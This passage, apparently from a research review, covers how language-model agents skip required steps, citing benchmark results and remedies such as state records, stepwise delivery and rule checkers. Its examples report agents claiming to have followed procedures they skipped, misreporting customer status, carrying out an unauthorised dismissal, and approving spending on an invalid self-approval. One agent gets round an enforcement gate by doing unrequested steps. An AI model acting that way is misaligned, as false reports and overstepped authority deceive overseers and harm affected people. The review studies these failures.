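| A plan or to-do list in text | The model rereads the list before acting | The model leaves the step off, or ticks it off without doing it |
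| Instructions in the context | The model follows them | The model overlooks them in a long conversation, or software removes them to save space |
| Tool descriptions | The model reads them when choosing a tool | The description covers what the tool does but not what must come first |
| An external record of the task | Software updates the record, then shows it to the model or blocks actions that conflict with it | The record is wrong, or the model ignores it |
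| A formal planner | The planner cannot build a valid plan without the step | The model omits the prerequisite when describing the task to the planner |

Learned knowledge, to-do lists, instructions and tool descriptions all work only if the model then writes the right action.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, argue that an agent needs more than tools and their descriptions to know when to use each tool and in what order. They propose adding skills, which are reusable written procedures with supporting files and conditions for their use. For example, a refund skill could list the order lookup, the identity check and the payment. But if its conditions mention only refunds and a customer asks for store credit, the agent may not load the skill and so may miss the identity check.

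### Can models tell what an action requires?

An agent can follow a familiar routine without working out which steps depend on which. To test this ability directly, *ACPBench* (2024) splits planning into separate yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, ask models to produce the answers themselves. Their benchmark has 130 questions for each of eight tasks, and a program checks every answer. Many questions involve a ferry that carries one car at a time between two ports:

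- The ferry is in port with a car on board, and the model must list every possible action. The answer is to unload that car or sail to the other port. Loading a second car is impossible because the ferry must be empty.
- A plan loads a car, sails across and then tries to load the same car again. The model must give the position of this impossible action.
- A plan delivers two cars but includes a pointless return trip. The model must remove one action, or two consecutive ones, and leave a valid plan.
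- The model must name a landmark that is neither true at the start nor part of the goal. If a car has to cross the water, one answer is that the car is on board at some point. In a grid task with a locked door, it may be that the agent has the key.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. The table compares the best earlier scores with those of Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest models they tested, when it reasoned step by step.

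| Task | Best score, 2024–25 models | Qwen3.5-27B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find where a plan fails | 78% | 93% |
| Name a landmark | 56% | 54% |
| List all possible actions | 44% | 39% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 13% | 7% |

The comparison is rough, because Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, which may have cut off some reasoning. Scoring for possible actions is also strict. A list with one missing action scores zero, so a model can fail this task while knowing the preconditions of most actions. The best earlier score for removing unneeded steps was 65%, and Huang and colleagues rated this the easiest of the eight tasks for the newer models, based on a statistical analysis.

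Language models seem better at recognising a landmark than at finding one. Averaged over the models that Huang and colleagues tested with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 78% on yes-or-no questions about landmarks and 29% when the model had to name one. Guessing explains only part of the gap, because a model that knew 29% of the answers and guessed the rest at even odds would score about 65% on the yes-or-no questions. An agent at work usually has no list of candidates, so it has to find the landmarks itself.

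Larger models were much better than smaller ones at judging single actions and their effects, but hardly better at landmarks and reachability. However, Qwen3.5-27B's landmark accuracy rose from 54% to 65% when it was given a memory modelled on Reflexion, a method in which a model stores written reflections on earlier attempts.

The newer tests did not include the largest proprietary models, which may do better. An agent can also achieve a landmark without naming it. GPT-OSS-20B named a correct landmark in 47% of Kokel and colleagues' questions and listed all possible actions in only 3%. But in the maze tests described earlier, it picked up the key every time it needed one.

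PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes tasks on writing, executing and checking whole plans. One of its domains, Mystery Blocksworld, renames the actions and facts in the familiar block puzzle. Picking up a block becomes "attacking" an object, and the hand being empty becomes "harmony". Before attacking an object, the model must make sure that harmony and other facts with equally unhelpful names are true. Everyday knowledge of blocks doesn't help, so the model has to work from the stated preconditions.

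### Letting a symbolic planner find the steps

A language model can also hand the search to a symbolic planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system that works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the objects, goals and constraints from a written request.
2. It writes them in PDDL, including the preconditions and effects of each action.
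3. A symbolic planner searches for a plan.
4. Language models use error logs to repair the PDDL, and the planner tries again, within a budget of four rounds.
5. A language model translates the finished plan into ordinary language.

This system was compared with the same models working alone on four PlanBench domains. Each figure is the average success rate over three runs of 50 problems.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
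|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but barely improved Gemini's. GPT-5.4's low scores may also be partly due to how the researchers ran it, because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% without the planner, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5-mini also judged each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, which is less reliable than checking the plan with a program.

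An omitted precondition leads the planner to a faulty plan, as the forgotten key did in the earlier example. If the language model leaves out that the ferry must be empty before it loads a car, the planner will produce a plan that loads every car at once. A validator that checks this plan against the same PDDL will accept it, so the repair rounds may never begin. PlanBench avoids much of this problem by stating the preconditions in the question. Ordinary requests often leave them out, and *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of this approach, lists ambiguous input and assumptions among the difficulties in evaluating the models' translations.

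Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B translate each task into a Python program that explored the task's possible states. The translation or the exploration was wrong for 92 of the 130 landmark questions, and landmark accuracy fell from 54% to 22%. Whenever the program explored the states correctly, the final answer was right. These counts combine missing preconditions with other mistakes, so they can't be used to calculate how often the model omitted a precondition.

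Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring that. They had language models turn a project brief, which stated each step's prerequisites, into a dependency graph. The models got 99.5% to 100% of the dependencies right. They were less reliable after the user changed the plan: accuracy on a step's new prerequisites ranged from 81% to 98%, and the smallest model handled dropped prerequisites correctly only 68% of the time. Omissions therefore seem rare when a text lists every prerequisite, but these results don't establish how often models miss unstated ones.

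### How strongly should stored state influence the agent?

Zhang and colleagues used these graphs to test four levels of influence. An agent managed a procurement project with 5 to 18 steps, such as sending a request for quotes or selecting a vendor. Each episode was a conversation with 44 user turns, in which the user asked for steps out of order. Midway through, the user cancelled one step, changed the prerequisites of the steps that depended on it, and dropped another prerequisite.

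Each step has the status "to do", "blocked", "done" or "cancelled". A step is blocked while any of its prerequisites is unfinished. It becomes done only when the agent issues a valid receipt containing a code for the step and a new work-order number, not when the agent merely claims to have finished it.

An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every requested step once its prerequisites were met, carried out no blocked, cancelled or unrequested steps, and repeated a finished step only when the user clearly ordered it. The table shows success rates for graphs of 15 steps with a prerequisite density of 0.3, the denser of the two settings. Each figure comes from 128 episodes.

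| Level of influence | What the agent receives | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | The brief and the conversation | 32% | 50% | 63% |
| Checklist | Also an exact list of each step's status | 36% | 59% | 88% |
| Directive | Also an instruction for the current request, such as "already done" | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| Enforcement | The directive, plus a gate that refuses actions that conflict with the record | 97% | 98% | 93% |

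Keeping state only as text failed for both open Qwen models at every graph size. With the raw transcript and no reasoning at each turn, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 34% to 50% of episodes. Reasoning raised this to between 63% and 82%, still below directives and enforcement at every size. Reasoning solved the problem only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the study's frontier model, which succeeded in all 32 episodes with reasoning and 11 of 32 without. With so few episodes, its true success rate with reasoning could still be as low as about 89%. The brief also had to state that each step should be done only once. Without that sentence, the model succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes even with reasoning.

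The directives worked better than the checklist even though their information, which came from a graph that the agent's own model had built, was less accurate. The directives stated what the record implied for the current request, which the agent had to work out for itself when it used the checklist.

Most of the failures with text alone were repeated steps rather than missed prerequisites. In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again with a new work-order number, but didn't ask for it to be redone. Given either the transcript or the checklist, the agent booked the work again, although the checklist marked it as done. When Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 such turns with Qwen3-235B, it repeated the step in 52 of them, and in 42 of those it never mentioned that the step was done. It typically applied the dependency rule, found the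 prerequisites complete and went ahead without checking whether the work was still needed.

Writing a status list seems to help an agent more than reading one. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 79% of the 15-step episodes when it kept its own list, compared with 59% when it received the exact checklist. Nobody verified the model's list, and the model still repeated some finished steps.

### Where directives and enforcement fail

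Directives work only if the agent obeys them. When the correct response was not to act, Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 85% of directives, Qwen3-235B 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro all of them. Enforcement does not depend on obedience, but its advantage over directives is uncertain for Qwen3-235B. The difference was significant under the main scoring, which counted a receipt quoted inside a refusal as a completed action, but not under an alternative scoring that ignored such quotations.

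A gate also cannot make the agent act, and it blocks correct work if its graph is wrong. Across ten sets of enforcement episodes with Qwen3-235B, the agent failed to complete 68 required steps, 35 of which the graph had wrongly marked as blocked.

Directives and enforcement also need a model to match each user request to a step. This matching was almost perfect with the standard wording, but accuracy fell to about 97.7%, or roughly one mistake per 44-turn episode, when another model reworded the requests. Success fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with enforcement, while the transcript and checklist results did not change significantly. An agent that obeys instructions will skip a necessary step if the system wrongly reports that step as done.

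In a version with real software tools, the smaller Qwen model sometimes got past the gate another way. When the user requested a blocked step, it carried out the missing prerequisites itself and then the step. The gate allowed each action because its prerequisites were complete by then. A symbolic planner would do the same, but the user had told the agent to perform steps only on request. A stricter gate, which also refused any step the user had not just requested, raised success from 88% to 96%.

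Zhang and colleagues also tried the approach on two outside benchmarks. On airline customer-service tasks, enforcing the written policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. On PM-Bench, where an agent must notice when it is time to do something it was asked to do earlier, showing the record worked best, at 77%, compared with 70% to 72% for directives and enforcement. Deciding whether it is time requires interpreting free text, and if that interpretation is wrong, enforcement can block the step that is due.

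## How often do language-model agents skip required steps, and why?

In the procurement tests, agents repeated finished steps more often than they missed prerequisites, but they had a short brief that listed every prerequisite. In ordinary office work, the rule that requires a step may be on page 60 of a company handbook, and the request may not mention it. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover this situation. Some count failed tasks, some broken rules and some missing tool calls, so they don't give a single rate of skipping.

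*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,811 tasks with operating procedures from ten fields, such as patient intake and aircraft inspection. An agent that only called functions succeeded in 27% of tasks on average, and one that alternated written reasoning with actions succeeded in 48%. These figures are from June 2025 and are a poor guide to current agents. *SOP-Bench* also describes how unclear real procedures can be. One clinic's registration document requires staff to verify a patient's insurance at steps 4 and 6, without explaining how to do it or why they should do it twice. An agent could reasonably mistake the second check for a duplicate.

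### Work under a long handbook

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies, each with its own files and simulated services such as email and chat. A typical task is to handle the day's unread email according to the company's handbook, which is 20 to 124 pages long. The researchers changed the rules and thresholds for every task so that a model can't rely on a version it remembers. Programs then check 824 criteria, about 13 per task. Most require a particular result, and 28% require that the agent did nothing forbidden.

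A run passes only if it meets every criterion. On the July 2026 leaderboard of 30 configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, passing 36.2% of runs. The best configuration from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%.

Such strict grading turns a modest error rate into a low score. An agent that met each of 13 independent criteria 92.5% of the time would meet all 13 in 36% of runs. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%, and GPT-5.5's from 21.5% to about 32%. They calculated these more lenient scores only for models tested in June, before Fable 5 joined the leaderboard. They argue that the missed criterion is often an important control, such as an approval, but they don't report how often.

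The scores can also be too high. The programs inspect the files, messages and records left at the end of a run, but not the trace. An agent that skips a check can therefore still pass if the check would have found nothing wrong, unless a criterion requires a record of the check.

### Successful runs that broke the procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for violations hidden in successful runs. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated airline and retail customers. It grades runs mainly by the final state of a database. They ran three models from 2025 four times on each task, then had GPT-5 read the full transcripts alongside the company's policy.

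A success counted as clean only if the agent obeyed the policy, respected the customer's wishes, answered their questions, and accurately described the policy, the data and its own actions.

| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
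| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one requirement. Excluding these successes also changed the ranking of the models, and Mistral no longer beat Kimi in retail.

Skipped steps account for only part of this, because an agent also loses its clean success if it misstates a fact such as a baggage allowance. Among the flagged airline successes, 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, were actions that broke the policy, which include forbidden actions as well as missing checks. The number of expected actions that an agent never took averaged between 0.23 and 0.30 for GPT-5 and Mistral, and about 0.7 for Kimi. Mistral left out no more actions than GPT-5 but had far fewer clean successes, largely because it misreported data and rules.

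The judge was fairly reliable when it reported a violation. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model. This review could not reveal violations the judge had missed.

### Which steps go missing

A grader has to examine the trace to identify the missing steps. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) had a language model read procedural manuals and write checks such as "the agent must call the inventory tool before it assigns a warehouse worker." The model also wrote a separate formal description of each procedure, and a logic solver searched for traces on which the checks and the description conflicted. After repairs and a manual review, 285 tasks in six domains remained. Six models attempted each task five times and failed 10,895 checks in total.

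| Reason for the failed check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A required call was missing | 6,349 | 58% |
| A call that an ordering rule refers to was missing | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made the calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted alternatives | 105 | 1% |

Agents therefore left calls out much more often than they made calls in the wrong order. The 76% in the first two rows is a share of failed checks, not of required steps. One omission can fail several checks, and a call with the wrong arguments counts as missing.

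Most of the commonly missing calls were to tools that gather information. Six such tools, including ones that look up an item or check stock, accounted for about a third of the missing required calls. Agents often went straight to an action that changed something, such as placing an order.

Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent wrote first, meaning that it changed something before it had read anything. In a domain on aircraft cabin safety, the five models they list did so in 35% to 66% of runs. Qwen3.6-36B, the strongest model overall, never wrote first in the airline and retail domains, and they suggest that this habit explains its lead there. The retail results fit this explanation poorly, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma4 never wrote first in retail either but passed only about 29% of runs. An agent can avoid writing first by making a single lookup, while a task may require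 six. The number of lookups may be more informative, because Qwen3.6-36B averaged 4.13 in its successful retail runs and the other models averaged between 1.84 and 2.56.

The models in this study were small. The open ones had 8 to 36 billion parameters, and the others were Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 75 tasks from American healthcare administration. The tasks involve asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance, reviewing such requests for the insurer, and enrolling patients in programs that coordinate their care. Agents had a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software, succeeded in 28.0% of runs.

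Chen and colleagues gave each of the 5,886 failed runs one main cause. A skipped required step was the main cause in 18.7% of these failures, or about 16% of all runs. Errors of medical or procedural judgment were more common, at 35.4% of failures. Some runs with another main cause may also have contained a skipped step.

The agents opened an average of 29.3% of the policies they needed. The reported figures for passed and failed runs imply averages of about 64% for care programs, 22% for insurers' reviews and less than 2% for requests to insurers. The last figure is so low partly because the answer key for those tasks refers to points in a decision tree by codes that agents seldom mention, so the overall average probably understates how much the agents read.

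Within each kind of work, successful runs opened more of the required policies than failed ones, for example 82% versus 63% in care programs. Configurations that read more also tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.77. Better models may both read more and succeed more often, so the correlation doesn't establish that more reading would have made the failed runs succeed.

The benchmark itself may be flawed. Every configuration failed the same 17 of the 75 tasks, which may be very hard or graded too narrowly. The best configuration's score also fell from 28.0% to 21.8% when a different model judged the runs.

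### Four ways to fail a required step

An agent may skip a required step entirely. In a retail task from *MANTRA*, a customer wants to swap one item in an order for another, but the order can no longer be changed. In each of its five runs, Qwen3.6-36B made six lookups and correctly left the order alone. Qwen3-8B and Gemma4, also in all five runs, looked up the order and immediately tried to change it without looking up either item.

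Sometimes the agent takes a required step too late. In one airline run from *Beyond Task Completion*, a customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 offered her a $50 certificate "as a Gold member" before it looked up her account.

An agent can also complete a required step on time and then act contrary to what it found. A finance handbook in *HANDBOOK.md* requires a manager's approval, in a particular chat channel, for any unresolved item above $5,000. The only approval for one $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 found the message and looked up five users to find out who wrote it, but in its written reasoning it mistook the analyst for the finance controller. It cleared the item and told the real controller that every large item had a documented approval.

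Finally, an agent may claim to have taken a step that it skipped. In one run of *χ-Bench*, Grok 4.3 had to take a request for cataract surgery through an insurer's review. It described the routing of the case, a nurse's review and a doctor's sign-off, but it had made no tool calls.

The studies disagree about how common false claims are. Panavas and colleagues report that nearly every failed run they read ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook. In *χ-Bench*, fabrication was the main cause of only 0.8% of failures. Different counting rules probably explain much of this gap, since *χ-Bench* counts a run that misapplies a medical rule and then reports success as a medical error. In the τ-bench study, the agents' claims didn't match their actions in 1% to 21% of runs, depending on the model and domain. The benchmark itself caused some of those mismatches. In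 several, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn to act.

Each kind of failure needs a different test. A program can find a missing or late step by searching the trace. It can find an ignored result only if it also knows what that result required the agent to do. Finding false claims requires comparing the agent's report with the trace.

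### Why do agents skip steps?

One explanation is that agents lose track of details during long runs. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 15 models two numbers and a complete list of arithmetic operations, such as adding the first two results and then dividing by the second. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. In another test, average accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points when operations could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

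The decline with length doesn't by itself prove that models lose track of the procedure. A model that gets 98.3% of steps right, however long the list, would also finish 95 steps correctly only 20% of the time. But it would finish 5 steps correctly 92% of the time, well above the measured 63%, so a single error rate doesn't fit the averages. The averages also combine strong models with some that did badly at every length. Panda and colleagues found that failures often involved premature answers or too few steps, but make no claim about the cause. Their task has no tools, and every step is needed to get the right result, so it cannot test whether a model disregards a rule.

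In a test closer to office work, Chen and colleagues gave an agent all 25 cases of one kind in a single session. GPT-5.5's success rate on insurers' reviews fell from 32.0% to 2.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's on care programs fell by the same amount. In the sessions the researchers inspected, agents typically had 21 cases open at once and failed to finish most of them.

Loss of earlier text can't fully explain the poor results. The software running GPT-5.5 condensed the earlier conversation when it became too long, but Claude also did badly, even though it had room for the whole conversation. The experiment is good evidence that agents struggle with long sessions, but it increased the number of open cases along with the length, so it can't separate their effects.

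Another explanation is that a plausible request overrides the standing rule. In one *HANDBOOK.md* task, only two named people may authorize a dismissal, but a different person, a vice president, emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. In every run that Panavas and colleagues examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the order, including revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure. In one run, it had evidently found the rule, because it searched for written authorization from the two named people, but it went ahead after finding none. However, the researchers did not compare this task with the same task without the email, so the evidence for the email's influence comes only from reading traces.

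Agents may also skip steps because their training rewarded only the outcome. The τ-bench study shows that an outcome-based grader can give full marks to a run that broke the rules. If developers use such marks as rewards, the earlier refund calculation applies, and paying at once is worth 1, compared with 0.9 for checking first. This explanation is reasonable but still a conjecture, because none of these studies examined how developers trained the models or compared models trained with different rewards.

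It is equally uncertain how often agents skip a step because they can guess its result. Most orders are open to changes and most medical records are up to date, so an agent that assumes so will usually be right. Its correct answer is then an ungrounded answer, one given without the steps that were supposed to produce it. The next section discusses a study of delivering instructions one step at a time, which examines ungrounded answers. In the studies here, a missing lookup could mean that the agent guessed the result, overlooked the rule or never read it. Researchers could separate these causes by varying how predictable the result is while keeping the rule and the request the same.

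Some experimental evidence suggests that access to the rules matters. When Chen and colleagues removed the work instructions from the handbook, GPT-5.5's success rate on insurers' reviews fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. On requests to insurers, however, the agent did slightly better with both the work instructions and the medical library removed than with only one removed. The researchers attribute this to excessive checking, because an agent with part of the handbook sometimes refused to submit a request while it was uncertain.

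In *HANDBOOK.md*, a higher reasoning setting did not consistently raise scores, though it should have helped if agents skipped steps merely out of haste. It raised Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 percentage points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7. Each configuration had only 260 runs, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

### Does a skipped step matter if the answer is right?

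One could object that these studies penalize agents for harmless shortcuts. A customer who receives the correct refund has little reason to care how many lookups the agent made first. Grading the procedure can also enforce steps that nobody needs, whereas an agent graded only on the outcome is free to find a better route. Anand and colleagues had to remove some of their own checks for this reason, including one that allowed a patient's mineral test only once, although the manual set no such limit.

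Outcome graders can also reject a valid solution. In one airline task, a customer could neither cancel nor change her ticket, so GPT-5 offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. She accepted, but the simulated conversation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking. The run passed, but it would have failed if GPT-5 had made the booking, because the grader required the database to stay unchanged.

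The main reply to the objection is that a right answer in one case is weak evidence that the agent will get the next one right. An agent that never checks identities goes wrong only when an impostor asks for a refund, so it would score well on a benchmark of ordinary cases. A pharmacy task in *HANDBOOK.md* tests an exception. Under the handbook, laboratory results are valid for six months, and the patient's result is one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the laboratory report. The same behavior would have produced a correct submission if the sample had been two days newer.

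Some steps also have a purpose beyond improving the answer. A company may have to prove to an auditor that a second person approved a payment. Even if the $7,500 expense was legitimate, the analyst's approval of it defeats the control, which exists so that nobody can approve their own spending. The record of the approval is part of the required result, so a designer can have an outcome grader check for it, as long as the grader verifies who gave the approval rather than relying on the agent's claim.

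Shortcuts do more harm when the agent also files a false report, because the report misleads people who might have caught the shortcut. After the pharmacy submission, Gemini reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure." In the airline case, GPT-5 transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member, although its own lookup had returned "regular." A colleague who trusted the note could have given her compensation she was not entitled to. The run still received full marks because the agent had looked up her account and left the database unchanged.

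The objection is strongest for information steps whose answer the agent already has from a reliable source. If the agent has just read an order's status, and the status couldn't have changed since, a second lookup adds nothing. A fair grader would then check whether the agent had the information before it acted, instead of requiring a particular call. The objection doesn't excuse skipping a step that a rule requires, such as getting a second person's approval, even if the agent knows what that person would probably decide.

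## What gets language-model agents to carry out required steps?

Designers have three main ways to stop a language-model agent from skipping steps. They can change how the agent receives the procedure, check its actions while it works, or train it to follow procedures. Each approach has drawbacks and can produce an agent that makes the required calls without using the results.

### Releasing one step at a time

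Schabert and Peters (2026) tested whether agents follow a procedure better when they can see only the current step, in *One Step at a Time*. In one condition, the model had the whole procedure in its instructions. In the other, a server released one step, waited for the model to carry it out and report what it had done, and then released the next. The procedure's content was the same in both conditions. It named the tool for each step, gave the thresholds for decisions, and used words such as MUST and SHOULD to mark what was compulsory.

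The experiment had 15,475 trials with four open-weight models on 13 of the domains in SOP-Bench, the benchmark of industrial procedures. The main results cover 12 domains because one procedure branched too widely for the compliance measure. A run counted as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the tools expected for the task. A correct answer from any other run counted as ungrounded. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that followed the procedure and gave a correct answer.

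| Model | Ungrounded answers, whole procedure | Runs that followed the procedure, whole → stepwise | Grounded accuracy, whole → stepwise | Change in raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.5% | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.1% | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 2.1% | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.3% | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

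With stepwise delivery, ungrounded answers fell to 0.2–0.3% of trials for every model. Ministral, the smallest model, gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy. Its raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. Most of the grounded gain therefore came from answers that would have been correct anyway but were now backed by tool calls. The three larger models lost raw accuracy.

The problem was worst in a domain about verifying businesses, where 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded when it had the whole procedure. With the whole procedure, DeepSeek gave 73 correct answers on the 90 tasks, 37 grounded and 36 ungrounded. Stepwise delivery eliminated the ungrounded answers but didn't increase the number of grounded ones, leaving 35 correct answers. Kimi did better with stepwise delivery, as its grounded answers rose from 37 to 54.

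### Clearer instructions, more shortcuts

Making a procedure more explicit can encourage shortcuts. In a separate comparison using DeepSeek V3.2, Schabert and Peters rewrote the original procedures in the MUST and SHOULD style. Raw accuracy rose from 60.8% to 82.6% and grounded accuracy from 60.6% to 78.4%, but the share of correct answers that were ungrounded also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. When the procedure spelled out the decision rules, the model could sometimes infer the answer from the task description without using the tools.

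In early experiments, adding the keywords without other changes had a negligible effect. The rewrites that helped also matched tools to steps, stated thresholds and covered unusual cases.

Models may also answer from memory. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where functions and classes were defined in public Python projects, and gave them tools for reading the files. The largest, Qwen3.5-397B, answered about half the questions correctly, but every correct answer contained at least one name, path or number that no tool had returned. When it was told to answer only from the files or refuse, 59.4% of its answers were correct but unsupported and 0.3% were correct and supported. Across the models, accuracy under the ordinary instructions fell from 52% to 24% as projects became less popular. This is consistent with the models recalling their training text, although popular projects may also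 differ in size and complexity.

### What the stepwise trial measured

The half-the-tools threshold makes the results for the larger models look more robust than they are. If a run has to call every expected tool, stepwise delivery lowers compliance from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. Schabert and Peters could not determine which threshold is fairer, because SOP-Bench does not list the tools each task needs. When they inferred the list from successful runs of one condition, the other condition looked worse.

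The measure also ignores the order of calls, their arguments, and whether the agent used the results. Part of the improvement follows from the design, because an agent cannot see later steps until it has worked through the earlier ones. However, the server relies on the model's own report that it has finished a step.

Stepwise delivery, which shows the agent one step at a time, worked best where agents had often abandoned the procedure. Grounded accuracy rose by an average of 39.8 points in detecting fake web traffic. It fell by 21.6 points in video classification and 14.0 points in one of two domains on referral fraud, where the agent has to choose between branches. With stepwise delivery, the agent cannot look ahead to find the branch that fits its case.

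With stepwise delivery, an agent also cannot work around a mistake in the procedure. In pilot runs on customer service, one step led agents to escalate a case before considering whether it was already resolved. Reordering the options cut the accuracy penalty from 14 points to 4. The reports from each step made this fault easy to find. However, the researchers used only these reports to correct the procedures, and they did so on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation, which may have favored stepwise delivery.

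Sending the growing conversation back to the model at every step made each trial cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and take 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. Storing the repeated text, which the researchers did not do, would lower the cost. Ministral with stepwise delivery still cost $0.010 per trial, compared with $0.044 for Kimi, so a company could choose the small model and accept its lower accuracy.

### Checking each call against the rules

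Enforcement keeps the procedure in the agent's instructions and adds a checker between the agent and its tools. In AgentLTL, a designer writes rules in temporal logic, such as "a search must come before the final answer." Before each tool call, the checker adds the proposed call to the trace and tests whether it would break any rule in a way that no later step could fix. It checks rules about what must eventually happen when the run ends.

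Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of workflow that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools performed arithmetic and had meaningless names such as "tool_a", so a model could not guess their results. The researchers generated the compliance rules from correct reference traces instead of translating written manuals. The compliance score is the weighted share of these rules that a run satisfies.

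They compared two ways of responding to a violation. One blocks the call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. The other also blocks the call, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance, no checker | Block and warn | Block, then end the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
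| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. Three models complied less when the checker ended the run than when there was no checker, because they could no longer recover from their mistakes. Accuracy hardly changed, and warnings raised it by an average of 1.9 percentage points.

In AgentLTL, agents lost most of their score by making calls in the wrong order, whereas in the MANTRA benchmark missing calls were far more common. The tasks probably explain the difference. AgentLTL's prompts spell out a long sequence, and agents seem to have saved effort by issuing calls together that should have been sequential. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence.

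### From a manual to guidance

A checker is more useful if it can work from an ordinary manual and tell the agent what to do next. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. One language model translates the manual into temporal logic and limits on the arguments of each call. Another writes test traces and labels them as allowed or forbidden according to the manual. A program checks whether the translated rules produce the same labels, and when they don't, the models revise the rules or the labels, whichever they judge to be wrong.

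One example is an agent that has to book a business trip from Toronto to Chicago. Its manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only when there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. In temporal logic, the first rule is (not booked) **W** distance checked, the same form as the refund rule. The duty to make the booking is **F** booked, which is met only if the booking succeeds.

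The software treats the rest of the run as a game against an environment whose replies the agent cannot control. For each position, it calculates which calls would leave no sure way to finish within the rules and which would help complete a remaining requirement. If the agent tries to book immediately, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. If the agent then asks for business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy.

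MENTOR also prevents the agent from ending the run while a duty is outstanding, which gives the agent a reason to complete it. In the MANTRA tests, however, the agent could stop after 25 calls even if duties remained.

Anand and colleagues ran each MANTRA task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, alone → with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, alone → with MENTOR |
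|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Treating patients in a game | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Some open models gained more on another benchmark. On its banking tasks, Gemma 4 rose from 33% to 80% and Llama 3.1 from 0% to 76%.

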